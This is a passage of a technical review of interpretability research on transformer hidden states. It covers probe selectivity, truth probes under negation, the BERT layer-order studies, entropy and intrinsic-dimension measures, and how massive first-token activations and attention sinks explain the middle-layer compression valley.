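Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted real tags with 97.5% accuracy and random tags with 91.9%, but the code lengths differed far more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the second layer, the real tags took 115 kilobits, so description length favours the first layer, while selectivity favours the second. The results differ because selectivity is lower when a layer makes words easy to recognise, whereas description length is shorter when the tags are easy to predict by whatever means.

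### Truth probes and held-out groups

A random split leaves the same shortcuts in the training and test data. A stricter test uses a kind of example that is absent from the training data. Poulis and colleagues' probes separated true from false city sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, or roughly 13% to 31% depth, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones.

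A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would mark the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia" as false, because Paris and Australia do not belong together. In the middle layers, the probes began to handle negation correctly.

Poulis and colleagues measured two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the first explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the second about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the second became dominant. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) selected layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B because true and false statements differed most there relative to the variation within each group. An analysis of that layer alone would examine the model partway through the shift from the first direction to the second.

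The depth at which probes can separate true statements from false ones also depends on the kind of statement. For one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", AUROC was still about 0.65 at layer 12, but the probes separated true equations from false ones well by layer 25. On statements that require counting across five cities, probes reached 0.82 at layer 25, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost orthogonal to the one found without the question.

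These results make high scores elsewhere harder to interpret. *DePass* (2025) reports truth probes for Llama and Qwen models whose accuracy rises with depth and often exceeds 90% in the middle-to-late layers, but it tests them on a split of the same dataset, which cannot rule out shortcuts like the one above. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a layer by averaging the raw outputs of probes at all layers to predict whether a model will answer truthfully. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, this method had the highest AUROC of those compared.

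### Readable information and used information

A model can hold information that it never uses. In the toy state (a, b, 10ab), a probe recovers the value of a perfectly. But if the output depends only on the third number, changing only the first number has no effect on the output.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this gap in 32 open transformers of up to 8 billion parameters. They used probes to reconstruct the grammatical links between words, then compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical version a higher probability. Across models, scores from the best-known type of probe explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. For some of the hardest pairs, they also checked whether the probe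 found the one link on which the choice depends, such as that between subject and verb. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time.

A weak correlation across models does not prove that any particular model ignores the information. An intervention tests that more directly. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, a researcher can remove it from the hidden state:

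h′ = h − (h·w)w

The remaining layers then run on h′. If the model's output changes in the predicted way, and removing a random direction of similar size does not have the same effect, the model was using something along w. Researchers can also add a multiple of w, or swap in the hidden state from a sentence that differs only in the property of interest. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information in another direction.

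Testing whether a model uses the information a probe recovers requires looking at the model's own output. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) added vectors to hidden states to change a word's form, for example from the past tense to the "-ing" form. They found large changes but measured them with their linear probe, so the results show that the vectors move states across the probe's boundary, not that the model would go on to write an "-ing" form such as "jumping".

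### The BERT studies and later qualifications

Older language software worked in stages, from parts of speech through sentence structure to meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found a similar order in the 24 layers of BERT-large: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

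They did not use a separate linear probe for each layer. One of their measures gave a probe a weighted mixture of all layers and recorded which layers received the most weight. The other gave the probe layers 0 to ℓ and recorded the improvement from adding the last one:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(0 to ℓ) − Score(0 to ℓ − 1)

This cumulative measure shows where information first becomes available. It is poorly suited to detecting where information is later lost, because the probe can still use the earlier layers.

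Tenney and colleagues found that this order held on average, but information about meaning was spread across much of the network, and individual sentences could depart from the sequence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after labelling Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

Liu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer and found no single progression from words to meaning. In transformers, the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle. They suggested that higher layers encode some aspects of meaning because those aspects happen to help with the pretraining objective.

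Li and Subramani extended the comparison to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). In English, accuracy for the base form started at 0.8–1.0 and fell with depth, while accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9–1.0 at every depth, so more abstract information did not replace grammar in later layers. Li and Subramani note that there are far more possible base forms than inflections, which could explain part of the difference.

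### Token identity and shared words

Rizwan and colleagues tested the shift from words to meaning more directly. They used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B.

The token-identity probe computes z = Wh + b at each layer and compares z with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the cosine similarities gives the probability of each token. W starts as the identity matrix, with a weak penalty for moving far from it. The training data were 50-token sequences from WikiText.

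The dip in probe accuracy described in the previous section spans roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy partly recovers in later layers, so the network does not steadily replace information about words with information about meaning.

A second test asks whether embeddings follow meaning or wording. Each triplet has an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a distractor d that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". After pooling the hidden states and scaling each embedding to length 1, Rizwan and colleagues measure the distance D between each pair. The success rate at layer ℓ is

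SR(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ 1[D(a, p) < min(D(a, d), D(p, d))]

The bracket equals 1 when the anchor and paraphrase are the closest pair, and 0 otherwise. If the three distances were in random order, the rate would be one third.

The example comes from CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts that supplied 125,000 triplets. The other dataset, SugarCrepe++, has 4,752 triplets of image captions, which the test uses without the images. Its distractors involve smaller changes, such as turning "open pizza boxes" into "closed pizza boxes" or moving a motorcycle from inside a building to outside.

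When Rizwan and colleagues averaged the token states, pretrained models often did worse in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off. Last-token embeddings tended to stagnate or improve slowly over the same layers. They were consistently worse than averaged embeddings on CounterFact, but the gap was usually smaller on SugarCrepe++. In the CounterFact example, the anchor and distractor end in the same word and both call for a place name next, which may make the last token particularly unhelpful for telling them apart.

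**Instruction-tuned models** closely followed the pretrained ones until about mid-depth, then improved faster. On SugarCrepe++, failures remained common even in the upper layers.

Embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or thing. On SugarCrepe++, they performed best when the main object changed and poorly when only an attribute or relation changed.

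Tokens are hardest to identify in the middle layers, where shared words also distort the distances between sentence embeddings most. Both can be true because a probe can use whichever directions best identify a token, while a distance depends on all directions, and most on those where the embeddings differ most. Two sentences with similar wording can therefore stay close even when a linear probe cannot reliably identify their individual tokens.

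Meaning can become harder to recover in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses. Accuracy fell at intermediate depths and then partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. Scores on embedding benchmarks also dipped in the middle layers for several types of task.

Shared words also affect practical tools such as BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing its token states with those of a reference summary. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles and had a language model write texts that reused each article's words without conveying its content. BERTScore rated these texts at least as highly as the real summaries in 64% of cases.

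## Measuring the spread and dimension of hidden states

Researchers can describe the shape of a whole cloud of hidden states without the labels that probes need. The two main ways are to count the directions in which the cloud spreads and to count the coordinates needed to describe it near any one point. One count can rise from one layer to the next while the other falls.

### Counting directions

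Suppose the rows of a matrix Z are N hidden states from one layer. The Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … measure how far the states extend along each principal direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Skean and colleagues define a family of matrix-based entropies from these shares:

S_α(Z) = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

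They mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, which is the simple form from the first section:

S₁(Z) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of directions. With four shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and the effective number is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 and the effective number is 1.18, although the cloud still extends in four directions.

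A single token with a long hidden state can produce this lopsided result. If four hidden states are at right angles to one another, three of length 1 and one of length 10, the eigenvalues are the squared lengths, 100, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total are almost exactly those in the example.

The formula also does not subtract the average hidden state, so the shares of "variance" are shares of squared distance from the origin. If all the states have a large component in common, that component counts as one dominant direction, however much the states differ in other ways.

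Effective rank is an older measure. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it from the singular values σᵢ of a matrix, which for Z are the square roots of the eigenvalues λᵢ:

qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

erank(Z) = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Taking square roots narrows the gap between large and small directions. In the lopsided example, the singular values are in the ratio 0.985 to 0.1, so the largest has a share of 0.767 and each of the others has a share of 0.078. This gives an effective rank of 2.23.

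Other studies use the participation ratio, which is the exponential of S₂, or count how many directions it takes to cover 99% of the variance. All these measures agree when the shares are equal, but they differ widely when one direction dominates:

| Measure | Four equal shares | Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ² | 4 | 1.06 |
| Exponential of matrix-based entropy | 4 | 1.18 |
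| Effective rank | 4 | 2.23 |
| Directions that cover 99% of the variance | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 4 |

A paper that reports "about one dimension" and another that reports "about three" may therefore be describing the same layer.

### Anisotropy and curvature

Anisotropy is the concentration of hidden states along a few directions. One way to measure it is to take the largest share, p₁. Another is to average the cosine similarity over all pairs of different states:

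A = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The largest share of variance, p₁, can be high even when the average cosine similarity is low. In the toy state (a, b, 10ab) from the first section, p₁ is 100/102, or about 0.98, which suggests extreme anisotropy. But the average cosine similarity is −1/3, because two of the four states point one way along the long axis and two point the other way. p₁ is high whenever the states lie along the same line, even if they point in opposite directions, which keeps the average cosine similarity from being high.

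Curvature treats the hidden states of a text as a path and measures how sharply the path turns from token to token. If zₖ is the state of token k and vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ is the step to the next one, the average curvature of a text with L tokens is

C = [1 / (L − 2)] Σ arccos( vₖ₊₁ · vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

A straight path has a curvature of 0. The four example states for "The river bank flooded" were (1, 1), (2, 5), (3, 4) and (2, 6), so the steps are (1, 4), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The path turns by 121 degrees and then by 162 degrees, for an average of about 141 degrees.

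### Tokens in a prompt and prompts in a dataset

The rows of Z can be the token states of one text or the embeddings of many texts. Skean and colleagues call the entropy in the first case prompt entropy. For dataset entropy, they average the token states of each prompt and apply the same formula to the averages.

The effective number for each prompt and the effective number for the dataset don't determine each other. If two prompts both have the token states (1, 0) and (0, 1), each prompt has an effective number of 2, but their average states are identical, so the dataset has an effective number of 1. If instead both tokens of one prompt have the state (1, 0) and both tokens of the other have (0, 1), each prompt has an effective number of 1 and the dataset has 2. A layer can therefore make the tokens within each prompt nearly alike and still keep the prompts far apart.

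### The compression valley in Pythia

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy at every layer of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer transformer, on passages from Wikipedia. Entropy dropped substantially in the middle layers and recovered later, a pattern called the compression valley. In BERT-base, which is trained by masked prediction, entropy stayed high throughout. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper valleys.

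The valley also develops during training. Over Pythia-410M's 143,000 training steps, prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers but changed little in the earliest layers after the initial phase.

Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each step of a layer's computation to find where it falls. The normalised copy that enters attention, the output of attention and the output of the feedforward network often showed only mild compression. Entropy dropped markedly once the layer had added those outputs to the residual stream. The tokens are therefore concentrated along few directions in the residual stream, but much less concentrated in the outputs each layer adds to it.

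Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as the model filtering information, and compare residual connections to a noise filter. Their measurements do not establish this, because entropy can fall without any loss of information, as in the toy network. A simpler explanation is that a single very long vector dominates the shares. The normalised copy, in which all tokens have similar lengths, is only mildly compressed, which suggests that this is the case. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the valley to such vectors, the massive activations of the first token.

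In one test on Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues replaced each token, with probability p, by a token that already occurred in the prompt. As p rose, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. They conclude that the model detects repetition and discards the redundancy. However, the input alone explains some of the fall. Pythia adds no position vector at the input, so repeated tokens start with identical hidden states, and the prompt's hidden states are less spread out even before the first layer.

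In another test, drawing the replacements from anywhere in the vocabulary raised entropy, mainly in the first few layers. Longer prompts also had higher entropy, as expected, because the maximum for N tokens is ln N (as long as N is no larger than the width of the stream). After normalisation for length, entropy grew more slowly than prompt length.

An average over prompts can hide differences between them. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reported that prompt entropy in some middle layers of transformers clustered around two separate values. The split was clearest in a set of medical chatbot conversations. Prompt length, semantic complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain it, and its cause remained unknown.

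### How far one quantity unifies the metrics

Skean and colleagues propose matrix-based entropy as "a single theoretical lens" for compression, geometry and invariance (how little typing errors change a text's embedding). The measures all use the matrix of dot products, but its eigenvalues alone do not determine the measures other than entropy.

Reordering the tokens can change the curvature but not the eigenvalues, so the entropy stays the same. In the example sentence, swapping the last two states changes the average curvature from 141 to 84 degrees. Invariance depends on which altered text is paired with which original. Shuffling the pairs breaks this match without changing the entropy of either set of embeddings. DiME, one of the invariance measures that Skean and colleagues use, compares the true pairs with shuffled ones.

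They also offer three theorems to connect the measures, and each has a problem.

**Theorem 1** is the inequality

erank(Z) ≤ exp(S₁(Z))

Skean and colleagues cite Roy and Vetterli for effective rank, but with that definition the inequality runs the other way. In the lopsided example, the effective rank is 2.23 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.18. The error is in the step of the proof that compares how uneven the two sets of shares are. The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, and squaring makes large shares larger and small ones smaller. The eigenvalue shares are therefore the more uneven set and have the lower entropy, whereas the proof assumes the reverse. The correct result is

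exp(S₁(Z)) ≤ erank(Z)

with equality when all the non-zero singular values are the same. A high entropy therefore guarantees a high effective rank, but a high effective rank does not guarantee a high entropy, as the theorem's authors had concluded. If one instead takes the effective rank of the Gram matrix K, whose singular values are the λᵢ themselves, the two quantities are identical and there is no inequality to prove.

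Theorem 2 relates prompt entropy to dataset entropy for hidden states of length 1, under strong symmetry assumptions about the model and the data. With N prompts and D dimensions, dataset entropy grows like log(D²/N) if every prompt has maximum entropy, but only like log(D²/N³) if every prompt has minimum entropy. However, the proof omits the division by the sum of the eigenvalues that is part of the definition of S_α. Within each case, the prompt averages all have the same length and point in random directions. Only this length differs between the cases, and the missing division would cancel it, so with the full definition, the assumptions lead to the same dataset entropy in both cases.

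The upper bound on mutual information from the second section, stated in Theorem 3, is an entropy H(Z) that Skean and colleagues interpret as dataset entropy. The bound is correct for a discrete Z, but H(Z) in the proof is the ordinary Shannon entropy. They describe it there only as "analogous" to dataset entropy and don't derive one from the other.

The measures may still be useful together. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all of them were strongly associated with scores on embedding tasks, and DiME, curvature and InfoNCE had some of the strongest associations. In BERT, the strongest were for dataset entropy and LiDAR, another invariance measure. An association across the layers of one model is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two curves that bend in the middle will tend to correlate.

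### Why matrix-based entropy is not mutual information

Matrix-based entropy uses only the hidden states, whereas mutual information relates two variables, such as the hidden states and the text. If a layer replaced its hidden states with random vectors, the vectors would spread in many directions and have high entropy but contain no information about the text.

Rescaling one coordinate changes matrix-based entropy but not mutual information. The number of vectors also limits matrix-based entropy, so a 100-token prompt can have at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, regardless of its text.

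Prompt entropy in Pythia falls in the middle layers and then rises. Mutual information between the text and the full set of hidden states cannot follow this pattern, because the data processing inequality prevents it from rising from one layer to the next. Prompt entropy instead measures how evenly the hidden states are spread, and they are spread less evenly in the middle layers.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

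Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when it is rolled up and extends in three directions. Counts based on eigenvalues would give up to three for the rolled sheet, because they fit straight axes to the whole cloud.

The usual estimator, known as TwoNN, needs only two distances per point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. It assumes that the points have roughly constant density within that small region. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the radius to the power d. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is (1/x)^d. For the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, this means

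P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

On a line, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a sheet, a quarter do, and in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand. The higher the dimension, the closer the two distances are to each other. The value of d that makes N observed ratios most likely is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

If the logarithms average 0.05, for example, the estimated dimension is 20.

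The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. Noise spreads points in all directions over very short distances, which inflates the estimate, while curvature distorts it over long ones. Researchers can adjust the scale by thinning out the data, so that the nearest neighbours are farther away, or by using more distant neighbours. Texts are also separate points, not a continuous surface, so *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) describes the estimate as the dimension a surface would have if the points had come from one.

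### Peaks and minima in protein and image models

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied TwoNN to two families of transformers. It averaged the token states of each input, so each protein or image became one point. The ESM-2 models, with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, predict masked amino acids in protein sequences. The iGPT models, with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters, predict the next pixel of a small image.

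In ESM-2, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 in order of model size. It then dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7 and rose back towards its input value near the end. In iGPT, it peaked early at about 25, 28 and 32, then fell to about 22 at 30–40% depth. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak near the output.

Valeriani and colleagues then measured how often each point's nearest neighbours shared its label. For proteins, the labels identified distant evolutionary relatives, and close relatives were excluded. This neighbour overlap was absent at the input, rose during the peak in dimension, stayed around 0.8 on the plateau and fell to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, labelled by ImageNet class, the overlap was highest at about 40% depth, near the minimum in dimension, where it reached 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35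 in order of model size.

The neighbours also changed most at the peak. In the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, only about half of each protein's neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. On the plateau of the larger models, more than 90% did. During training, the early peak formed first, and the plateau dropped to low dimension later.

Valeriani and colleagues propose choosing a layer by finding the minimum, which requires no labels. When they searched for related proteins with ProtT5-XL-U50, another protein model, this improved results by about 6% over using the last layer. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, using film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the curve had three peaks and two minima. Neighbour overlap was highest at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the layers.

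### Peaks in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied text in more detail in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They used OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each sample had 10,000 points, each the hidden state of the last token in a 20-token passage. Their estimator generalises TwoNN by comparing a point's distances to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbours. They chose k, typically around 32, from a range where the estimate was stable, and halving or doubling k made little difference.

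Intrinsic dimension was in the tens throughout. In four of the models, the first peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or roughly 20% to 60% depth. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first in every model except OLMo. Shuffling the words of the corpus kept the dimension low at every layer, and in Pythia the first peak grew during training, so this peak depends on learned processing of coherent text.

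Cheng and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to see what changed at the peak. The probes became much less accurate at predicting sentence length from about the start of the peak. The presence of particular words also became harder to detect, then easier again in later layers. Probes for swapped words, implausible substitutions and clauses in the wrong order reached their best or near-best accuracy within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. Accuracy on these five tasks mostly stayed high afterwards, so the peak marks where these properties become readable rather than a single best layer.

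They also compared neighbours between spaces. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each point's nearest neighbour in space A and finds its rank among the point's neighbours in space B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rank in B of i's nearest neighbour in A

A value near 0 means that close neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that closeness in A does not predict closeness in B. Neighbours at the peak predicted neighbours at the input poorly, but predicted neighbours at the peak of other models well. The models thus grouped passages similarly at their peaks.

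Next-token prediction tended to be better when the peak started earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction loss). This result comes from only five models and three corpora, and the models differ in many other ways.

These results seem to conflict with those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found information about meaning at the minimum after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in method, as they trained classifiers on last-token states, while Valeriani and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of averaged states. Distances depend on all directions at once, so a classifier could detect a property during the peak even if that property determines which inputs lie close together only after other variation has shrunk. The protein results fit this explanation, because the overlap rose while the dimension was still falling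 from its peak, but neither study tested both methods on the same hidden states.

### When local dimension rises and the spectrum narrows

Suppose the hidden states at one layer fill a flat sheet that extends equally in two directions, so the local dimension and the effective number of directions are both 2. The next layer stretches one direction a hundredfold and adds ten new directions, in each of which the states vary as much as in the unstretched one. With enough data points, each point's neighbours differ from it in 12 directions, so the local dimension rises to 12. But the stretched direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so the effective number of directions falls to 1.01.

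The effective number can also be larger than the local dimension. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) has a local dimension of 1, since t alone determines the position on it. Over a full cycle, its variance is equal in all four directions, so its effective number is 4.

Lee and colleagues found both kinds of gap in trained models. They measured last-token states in Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their sentences followed a template with 12 slots, each with 50 possible words. By tying neighbouring slots, they reduced the number of independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3. The TwoNN dimension was in the tens and hardly depended on model width, while the number of directions that covered 99% of the variance was in the thousands and grew in proportion to width.

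Reducing the number of independent choices lowered both the TwoNN dimension and the 99% count. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the TwoNN dimension but raised the 99% count. In seven of the nine models, the 99% count closely followed how poorly the text compressed with gzip, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 1.0, while the TwoNN dimension showed no significant correlation. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear 99% count reflects the variety of word sequences and the local TwoNN dimension reflects the structure of meaning. The evidence that the TwoNN dimension reflects meaning is indirect, because shuffling disrupts meaning but also makes the text unlike anything in the training data.

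The participation ratio gave a third estimate, which was lower than the TwoNN dimension. A count of all the directions that a cloud occupies should not be lower than that dimension, but the directions counted here covered only 60–80% of the variance. The ratio left out many narrow directions that still affected which points were neighbours, much like the ten new directions in the stretched sheet.

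The compression valley and the peak in intrinsic dimension can therefore occur at similar depths without contradiction. Prompt entropy measures the spread of all the tokens within a text, and one very long vector can dominate it. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension from the neighbourhoods of last-token states across thousands of texts, a set that excludes the long first-token vectors.

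Measures of spread and dimension don't reliably identify the best layer. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested several of them as rules for choosing a layer in 383 evaluations of text encoders. The oracle layer beat the last layer by an average of 3.00 percentage points. Choosing by effective rank gained only 0.45 points over the last layer, and choosing by intrinsic dimension lost 0.90.

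## Why transformer hidden states compress in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues, who first measured the compression valley, took it as a sign that the middle layers filter out irrelevant detail. If so, the hidden states of ordinary words should become more alike halfway through the network. The rival explanation is that the hidden-state vector of one token, usually the first, grows so long that it dominates the entropy calculation. Entropy would then fall even if the other tokens' hidden states stayed as spread out as before. The evidence since 2025 mostly supports the second explanation for the valley, but it doesn't show what happens to the other tokens.

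### How one token becomes so long

A massive activation is an extremely large value in the hidden state of one token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 2024, typically found fewer than ten such values in a model's hidden states, often a thousand times the usual size or more. They occur in fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token and sometimes on a full stop or line break. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) recounts that setting these values to zero makes a model perform much worse. Replacing them with their average over many texts changes almost nothing, so the model makes little use of how they vary from text to text.

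*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where the large values come from. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feedforward network of the second layer writes them into the first token's hidden state. Later layers add values to the same coordinates that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the large values stay in the residual stream until the feedforward network of layer 31 writes similar values with the opposite sign.

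Llama's feedforward network multiplies two projections of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For tokens with massive activations, the output in an affected coordinate k is roughly

FFN(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised hidden state, λₖ is a very large number, and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. A token whose state lies along s gets huge values in all of those coordinates at once, while most tokens get almost nothing.

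The first token reliably ends up along s because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it whatever the text. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in the first position, over 98% of items developed massive activations in each of seven Llama and Qwen models.

The causal mask also prevents the first token from receiving information from later tokens. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's hidden state at a given layer is the same for every text, so it has zero mutual information with the text.

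### How a head can attend and do almost nothing

Softmax makes an attention head's weights sum to 1, so the head cannot give every token zero weight. It can still leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. A token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink. Suppose a head has access to 100 tokens, and the first token's value vector has length 0.01 while the other value vectors have length 1. If the first token's score is 7.5 and the rest score 0, the first gets about 95% of the weight and the head's output has a length of at most about 0.06.

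A massive activation gives the first token nearly the same key in any text, which makes it easy for a head to attend to that token. Before attention, Llama models apply RMSNorm, a version of LayerNorm that rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. For example, RMSNorm turns the four-number states (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −4, 2, 1) into about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.008, 0.004, 0.002), so their keys are almost identical. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between tokens with massive activations. A head whose queries point towards this shared key will attend to the first token by default.

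Massive activations may also make a model's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that they do this by pushing hidden states away from the thresholds at which neurons switch on or off. The team also found massive activations in ResNet-18, an image network without attention. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6%. Zeroing the six largest also reduced the share of predictions that survived a small adversarial change to the token vectors from 6.6% to 1.0%.

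### Why a long token forces the entropy down

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, published in October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long first token must produce low matrix-based entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction, from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (all on the same line). The largest singular value of the matrix of hidden states then satisfies

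σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of squares we can get by projecting all the hidden states onto a single direction. Projecting them onto the first token's direction gives M from the first token plus αR from the others, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

The squared singular values add up to M + R. Writing c for M/R, the largest share is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

which approaches 1 as the first token grows. The entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions. This gives the upper bound

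H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

The bound holds whenever p is at least 1/r, a condition that a massive activation easily meets. The bound approaches zero as p approaches 1, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first has a hidden state of length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 1 and are at right angles to it. In one version, the 99 are also at right angles to one another, as spread out as they can be. In the other version, all 99 are identical. The effective number of directions is as follows:

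| Tokens and measure | 99 spread-out tokens | 99 identical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens, squared singular values | 1.0015 | 1.0010 |
| All 100 tokens, unsquared singular values | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| Long token removed, either measure | 99 | 1 |

Entropy computed from squared singular values is almost the same for the two texts, even though the ordinary tokens vary in 99 directions in one text and not at all in the other. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses unsquared values, which reduce this effect but do not remove it. A near-zero entropy can therefore fit either explanation of the valley.

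### Testing the link in trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B) and measured the first token's length, the entropy and the share of sink heads at every layer. They counted a head as a sink head if, on average, at least 30% of its attention went to the first token. The first token's length typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. Entropy collapsed at the same point, and the share of sink heads rose towards 100%.

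Across the models, the layer-to-layer change in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy (standard deviation 0.18). Its correlation with the change in sink heads one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. Some of the correlation with entropy arises because the entropy calculation includes the first token.

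Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently. All its token vectors start out long, and then all but the first shrink. This fits the theorem, which depends only on the ratio of the lengths.

An ablation tested cause and effect more directly. In the first layer of Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feedforward network adds to the first token, but left that token's attention output and all other tokens alone. The effects lasted through the rest of the network:

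| Llama 3 8B, middle layers | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Share of sink heads | 85–100% | 0% |
| First token's length relative to the others | 100 times or more | within a factor of 2 |

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in more than one stage. Removing one stage reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. In some models, however, attention sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

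The size of the recovery in Llama is hard to judge because the paper gives the entropies in bits but labels the same quantity as normalised in some plots. If 0.5 is in bits, the ablated model still uses only about 1.4 effective directions, and much of the compression would need another explanation. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, a 100-token text would have 10 effective directions.

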